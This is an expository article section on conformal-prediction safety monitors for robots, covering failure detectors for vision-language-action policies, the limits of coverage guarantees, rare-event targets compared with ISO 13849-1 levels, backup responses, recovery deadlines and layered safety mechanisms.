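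A team without recorded failures can look for departures from normal behaviour. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two such signals, the distance of the VLA's activations from those in its training data and the disagreement between successive plans. It raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its conformal threshold. If each threshold has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the combined rate could be up to 10 percent, by the union bound. The thresholds are constant because thresholds that change over time don't suit tasks whose length varies widely, such as a drawer task in the paper's tests.

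In six real tasks, disagreement between plans revealed jerky motion, and unusual activations revealed a robot that kept retrying the same action. Combining the two signals was more reliable across tasks than using either alone, though it was often not the best on a given task. The combination raised the time per step from 77 to 78 milliseconds for one VLA and from 136 to 139 for another. The competing methods drew 32 samples at each step and were too slow for live use. Seligmann and colleagues say their detector provides no formal safety guarantee and can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction.

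A robot that smoothly puts a cup in the wrong place may show nothing unusual in its motions. To detect such failures, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) track the objects instead in *Robot-WATCHDOG*. Their best score measures how far each object strays from its path in successful demonstrations, and whether pairs of objects move relative to each other as they did in those demonstrations. After calibration, it reached 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best competing methods reached 0.22 and 0.33. The score uses only the centre of each object, so it can't detect a cup placed upside down in the right spot.

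Rolland and colleagues call their error level approximate because they use the plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the rank rule's correction, so coverage can fall slightly short of the target. They also report that the observed alarm rates don't match the chosen level. The alarm sounded in 0.2 to 3 percent of normal steps at α = 0.05, and in 10 to 15 percent at α = 0.99. But these figures don't show whether the calibration worked, because they count steps, while α limits the share of whole runs with any alarm. A bigger concern is that the calibrated results are averaged over α from 0.80 to 0.95, which would permit a false alarm in most successful runs. The best-performing score did, however, also do well on some tasks at α between 0.05 and 0.15.

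Detectors that use a VLA's activations usually need new training for each VLA, because every model arranges its activations differently. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses signals intended to mean the same thing in any model. It measures how varied the robot's recent actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions match the changes the robot observes. When a robot freezes, its actions vary too little. When it moves as if holding an object it never grasped, its actions only weakly match the changes it observes.

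No single signal worked for every model. With a simple classifier, variety alone gave a balanced accuracy of 86 percent for π0 but only 55 percent for a model called GR-1, where guessing would give 50 percent. The link between actions and changes gave 55 percent for π0 and 97 percent for GR-1. A detector that combined all three signals reached 70 percent accuracy on real tasks without labelled failures from the new setting. A conformal guarantee doesn't carry over with the score, so to limit false alarms on the new robot, a team would still have to record successful runs there and recalibrate the threshold.

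## What a conformal guarantee leaves uncovered

Recalibrating on a new robot can restore the guaranteed error rate, but that rate doesn't determine where the errors fall, how many accumulate over a working day, or whether anyone can still act when the alarm sounds. These limits remain even when the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable.

### A guarantee that can fail whenever it rains

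Suppose 5 percent of the warehouse robot's encounters with workers take place in an open yard in the rain, and drops on the camera spoil every prediction there. If the margin holds in all dry encounters, coverage is exactly 95 percent, so the robot meets its target despite failing in every rainy encounter. Someone checking the recorded data might not notice the problem. If four of the 99 recorded encounters took place in the rain and produced the four errors above 0.43 m, the rank rule would still choose 0.43 m as the margin.

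In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of a predictor with a 5 percent error rate that is wrong for 10 percent of men and never wrong for women. Vovk remarks that both groups could object to the 5 percent figure. The learned score for camera images had a milder form of this problem, covering small objects more often than large ones.

A robot's users would prefer conditional coverage, which holds in each situation x separately:

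P(outcome in region | situation = x) ≥ 1−α for every x.

Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) that no useful method can guarantee coverage in each particular situation from finite data without further assumptions. Vovk's version of the proof shows that if the outcome is a number, such as a distance, a method with this guarantee would have to return an infinitely large region with probability at least 1−α in nearly every situation. If the outcome is one of ten obstacle types and α is 0.05, the method would have to list at least 9.5 of the ten on average.

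The proof uses the fact that a situation described by speed, heading and brightness almost never recurs exactly. One can therefore mark out a neighbourhood around today's situation so small that the K calibration recordings almost certainly contain no case from it. A second world could be identical except inside this neighbourhood, where outcomes scatter over an enormous range. The recordings would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method would return the same region in both. Since the guarantee must also hold in the second world, that region has to be enormous, and there is no limit to how far outcomes there could scatter.

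The argument doesn't apply to situations that recur exactly. If a robot leaves the same dock in the same state every morning, a team can calibrate on earlier mornings alone. Some methods also approach conditional coverage as the data grow, if we assume that errors change only gradually from one situation to the next. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes another method, which achieves it approximately by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Such assumptions may be reasonable for a robot, but conformal prediction appealed to roboticists partly because it didn't need them.

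### The price of protecting a group

A weaker aim is to keep the error rate at or below α in every group of situations that makes up at least a share δ of all cases, without naming the groups in advance. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that running the rank rule at an error rate of αδ instead of α achieves this. If such a group had an error rate above α, its errors alone would push the overall error rate above αδ.

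For rain, with α and δ both 0.05, the rank rule has to run at an error rate of 0.25 percent. That takes at least 399 calibration cases, and with exactly 399 the margin is the largest recorded error. The first 99 encounters included an error of 1.10 m, so the margin would be at least that large, on dry days too. The robot could then no longer pass a worker in the 4 m aisle, which requires a margin of at most 0.9 m. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee does essentially better on average region size.

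Calibrating by group is usually more practical. The team sorts the calibration cases into categories, such as wet and dry, and applies the rank rule within each. Vovk proves that the error rate is then at most α in every category. Several of the monitors described earlier use this method by calibrating only on dangerous cases.

At α = 0.05, the wet category needs at least 19 cases, which takes about 380 encounters to collect. This is close to the 399 cases for the blanket method because both methods need enough rainy encounters. Separate groups let the robot use the large margin only when it's wet, but the number of encounters needed grows quickly when conditions combine. In the table, rain, darkness and crowding are each assumed to affect 5 percent of encounters, independently of one another.

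| Group | Share of encounters | Encounters needed for 19 cases | Encounters needed for 99 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5% | 380 | 1,980 |
| Rain and darkness | 0.25% | 7,600 | 39,600 |
| Rain, darkness and a crowd | 0.0125% | 152,000 | 792,000 |

The coverage of a particular margin also varies widely between calibration sets of only 19 cases, so the last column is more realistic.

The team also has to think of each group beforehand, and the robot has to recognise which group it is in. For example, a robot with a separate margin for wet conditions needs a way to detect rain reliably while it is raining. Calibrating on dangerous cases avoids this difficulty because the team can identify those cases after they happen. However, the average over dangerous cases can still hide a condition in which the monitor misses every dangerous case.

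Barber and colleagues also study a compromise that protects only groups of similar situations, such as all those within a certain distance of one another. They adapt split conformal prediction to do this and show that the size of the regions depends on how complicated the permitted groups are. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) calls finite-sample results of this general kind mathematically less satisfying but potentially very useful in practice. That seems fair for robots, because their designers can often name the few conditions that worry them most.

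### From one error in twenty to one in a million

Serious accidents are rarer than rain and harder to record, and the rank rule cannot extrapolate from common errors to rare ones. An error rate α of one in a million requires at least (1−α)/α = 999,999 calibration cases. If the guarantee is a limit on missed dangers, all of these must be dangerous cases. A team that wants 95 percent confidence that its own threshold meets this error rate needs about three million.

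At this level, exchangeability also has to hold almost perfectly. A shift in conditions of only 0.0001 in total variation distance could raise the error rate to about a hundred times the target.

Machinery standards do set targets this strict, but as hourly failure rates. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels, a to e, each with an upper limit on the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) lists ISO 10218 among the standards that govern the physical safety of industrial robots. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, replaced in 2025, made level d the usual requirement for a robot's safety functions.

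A conformal error rate is measured per prediction, encounter or run, rather than per hour. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, of which 100 are mistakes. The warehouse robot's monitor makes ten predictions a second, or 36,000 an hour. At α = 0.05, an average of 1,800 of them would be wrong. Even at α = 0.000001, the monitor would make an error about every 28 hours, and that rate is 36,000 times the limit for level d.

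Most of these errors would be harmless because nobody would be near the robot. They would also come in clusters. If a typical lapse lasts three seconds, 1,800 wrong predictions an hour amount to 60 lapses. Doubling the frame rate would double the number of wrong predictions without making the robot more dangerous. Converting the error rate per prediction into an hourly accident rate therefore requires knowing how errors cluster and how often they matter.

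A miss rate calibrated on separate dangerous situations is easier to convert. If dangerous situations arise λ times an hour and the monitor misses a share m of them, the rate of missed dangers is

r = λm per hour.

With two dangerous situations an hour and a miss rate of 5 percent, the monitor misses one every ten hours on average. To bring that below one miss per million hours, the miss rate has to be below one in two million, which requires about two million dangerous examples. At two an hour, collecting them takes about a million hours.

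It might seem easier to meet the target where danger is rarer, but the recording time stays almost the same. If a dangerous situation arises only once in 1,000 hours, a miss rate of one in a thousand is enough, and the team needs only 999 examples. Recording those also takes about a million hours. In general, the rank rule requires λ/r − 1 examples, and they arrive at a rate of λ per hour, so the recording time is

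1/r − 1/λ hours,

which is close to 1/r whenever r is much smaller than λ. The table applies this to the five performance levels, for one robot that works day and night.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Minimum recording time | Recording time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 34 years |
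| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years | 114 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,142 years | 3,420 years |

A fleet of 1,000 robots could record enough data for level d in six weeks. But the recordings have to show what happens when nobody reacts to an alarm, so at two dangerous situations an hour, about two million would have to unfold without intervention. A simulator could produce them safely, but the guarantee would then depend on the assumption that simulated and real dangers are exchangeable. The threshold would also have to catch the hardest of these examples, which would probably cause many more false alarms, as a stricter target did for the fire and smoke detectors.

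The comparison with ISO 13849-1 gives only a sense of scale, because the standard's hourly rate counts failures of the control system, such as a relay that sticks and no longer cuts the power. It doesn't count a neural network that runs as designed but doesn't detect a person in a dark coat. Such a miss is in one respect worse than a stuck relay, because the relay causes harm only if someone needs the stop before a technician finds the fault, whereas the monitor misses a person just when that person needs protection.

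### An alarm needs a response that works

A monitor could catch every danger and still prevent no accidents. The chance of preventing one is

P(alarm in time) × P(response works | alarm in time).

If the monitor warns in time in 95 percent of dangerous situations and the response works in 80 percent of those cases, the system prevents harm in 76 percent of dangerous situations. Conformal calibration usually bounds only the rate of timely warnings, and only if it counts late alarms as misses. The response's success rate can be much lower. In one test in the room with pillars, the drone with the backup controller crashed more often than missed alarms alone would explain.

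*AEGIS* (2026) measured how much an early alarm helps a robot run by a vision-language-action model. A small network reads the model's activations and hands control to a stronger model if it detects signs of failure in the first 30 percent of a run. In a confirmatory test with a sample of 700, this recovered 10.1 percent of the episodes that the weaker model fails by itself. That is a real gain for a robot that can't run the stronger model all the time, but about nine in ten of those episodes still failed, even with a warning system designed to act early and a better controller to take over.

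*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of robots that plan with learned predictions, distinguishes an alarm from runtime assurance, which also requires a backup controller and a condition for switching to it. The survey recommends reporting the delay and the share of successful recoveries alongside false alarms. Few of the conformal monitors come with these figures. Adaptive Conformal Filtering switches to a backup controller that has no safety guarantee of its own.

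Stopping isn't always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey, points out that a robot may fall if it stops while balancing, or drop a load it is carrying. Depending on the task, the safest option may be to put the object down, retreat slowly or hold still with less force. A person who takes over needs to know what the robot was doing, what hazard it detected and how much time is left. Even then, people react too slowly to prevent many falls and collisions.

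According to the same survey, the monitor itself can fail because its data is out of date, its threshold is wrong, the service it runs on goes down, or it raises so many alarms that operators stop responding. A calibration set contains only scores that the monitor computed, so a conformal bound does not cover cases where a frozen camera feed or a crashed program produces no valid score. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every condition a robot monitors, and keeping basic protection on the robot itself in case a remote monitor fails.

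### How long to wait before taking over

A backup that takes over too early can also do harm by interrupting a controller that was about to recover. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, encountered this problem with a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller identifies the faulty actuator during flight and adjusts its commands. The controller recovered in 97.8 percent of cases when a fault reversed an actuator's effect, and in 94.4 percent when a fault changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that didn't allow for faults never recovered.

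The spacecraft also had a safety shield that switched to a safe hold and stayed there, which could suppress even the capable controller. Shojaei's recovery-deadline certificate, published in June 2026, addresses this by using split conformal prediction to set a deadline for the controller to recover. The shield takes over only if the controller misses that deadline. With this rule, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover.

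The rank rule can set such a deadline from recorded recovery times. Suppose the warehouse robot has a controller that adapts to a slipping wheel, and the team simulates 99 faults from which it recovers. If the 95th shortest recovery takes 1.8 seconds, at least 95 percent of new recoveries of the same kind will finish within 1.8 seconds, so a deadline of 1.8 seconds will make the backup interrupt at most 5 percent of them.

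This guarantee limits unnecessary takeovers, not harm. If the slipping wheel makes the robot drift sideways at 0.2 m/s, it can drift 0.36 m in the 1.8 s before the backup starts. If a shelf is 0.3 m away, that deadline is too late, however well the team calibrated it. The wait and the backup's manoeuvre must both fit within the time before a collision. If they don't, the backup must take over earlier, which will interrupt some recoveries that would have succeeded.

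The backup's manoeuvre can take up much of that time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designed backup controllers for a pendulum that must recover within a fixed time. Designs with deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds were usable, but those with a 1-second deadline worked from too small a set of states to be usable.

Shojaei's result also depends on the kind of fault. For faults outside the range used in training, a retrained controller succeeded only 57 to 67 percent of the time, and training on four times as much data from within that range lowered that rate. Recovery times recorded for familiar faults are a poor guide to how long to wait when a fault is unfamiliar. The deadline is still useful as a fixed limit for the controller, but the 95 percent guarantee no longer applies.

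### One layer among several

Supporters of conformal monitoring can answer that nobody should expect it to meet a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. In their view, a statistical bound makes a learned component more dependable, while simpler mechanisms such as emergency stops and speed limits protect people when the component fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* supports this approach. It treats conformal bounds as statistical evidence, valid only for the sampling process behind them, and recommends combining them with formal proofs, physical tests and records from real use.

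A second safety layer can catch dangers that a conformal monitor misses, as long as the two layers fail for different reasons. Suppose the monitor misses 5 percent of dangers and a separate stop misses one in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both layers miss one danger in 20,000. But if both depend on the same camera, fog may disable them together, and the second layer then adds little protection. A shared computer can cause the same problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module lets a complex controller act only if a simple safety controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards. This protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against an operating-system crash that stops the decision module or the safety controller.

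Mathematical proof can rule out one source of failure, errors in the monitor's own logic. *LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for people and robots that work side by side. It is written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The monitor reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and an emergency signal. It compares them with fixed thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels and chooses the matching action.

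| Risk level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | person far away | continue |
| Warning | person fairly close, or robot too fast | reduce speed |
| Danger | person too close, or contact force too high | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop |

Rashid proves that the monitor lets the robot continue unhindered only when the risk level is safe, and that it always chooses the mildest action its policy permits. The proofs apply to the code that actually runs, for every possible combination of readings and thresholds. Testing cannot cover all of these combinations, and the seven scenarios in the case study are mainly illustrations.

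The proofs show that the monitor follows its specification, even when thresholds are badly chosen or sensor readings are wrong. If an engineer sets the stop distance to zero, or a sensor reports 3 m when the worker is 1 m away, the monitor still meets its specification and the robot keeps driving. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to each application and has not yet connected the monitor to a robot or live sensors.

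Conformal prediction can help fill this gap. Suppose the robot must stop whenever a worker is within 0.5 m, and the team calibrates its distance sensor on encounters in which a worker came that close. If the sensor overestimates the distance by at most 0.2 m with 95 percent probability, the team can set the stop distance to 0.7 m. The proof ensures that the robot gets the command to stop at every reading below 0.7 m, and the conformal bound ensures such a reading in at least 95 percent of close encounters. The combined guarantee is still 95 percent, because the proof prevents programming errors from lowering this figure but can't raise it.

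A fixed speed limit protects people whether or not the robot detects them. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot needs up to 1.05 m to stop, including the distance it travels in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage. At 0.3 m/s, it needs up to 9 cm, but the 30 m detour round the end of the row takes 100 seconds instead of 20. An operator will therefore want the robot to drive faster when nobody is nearby. If the robot relies on the conformal monitor to determine when nobody is nearby, the workers' safety again depends on the monitor's miss rate.
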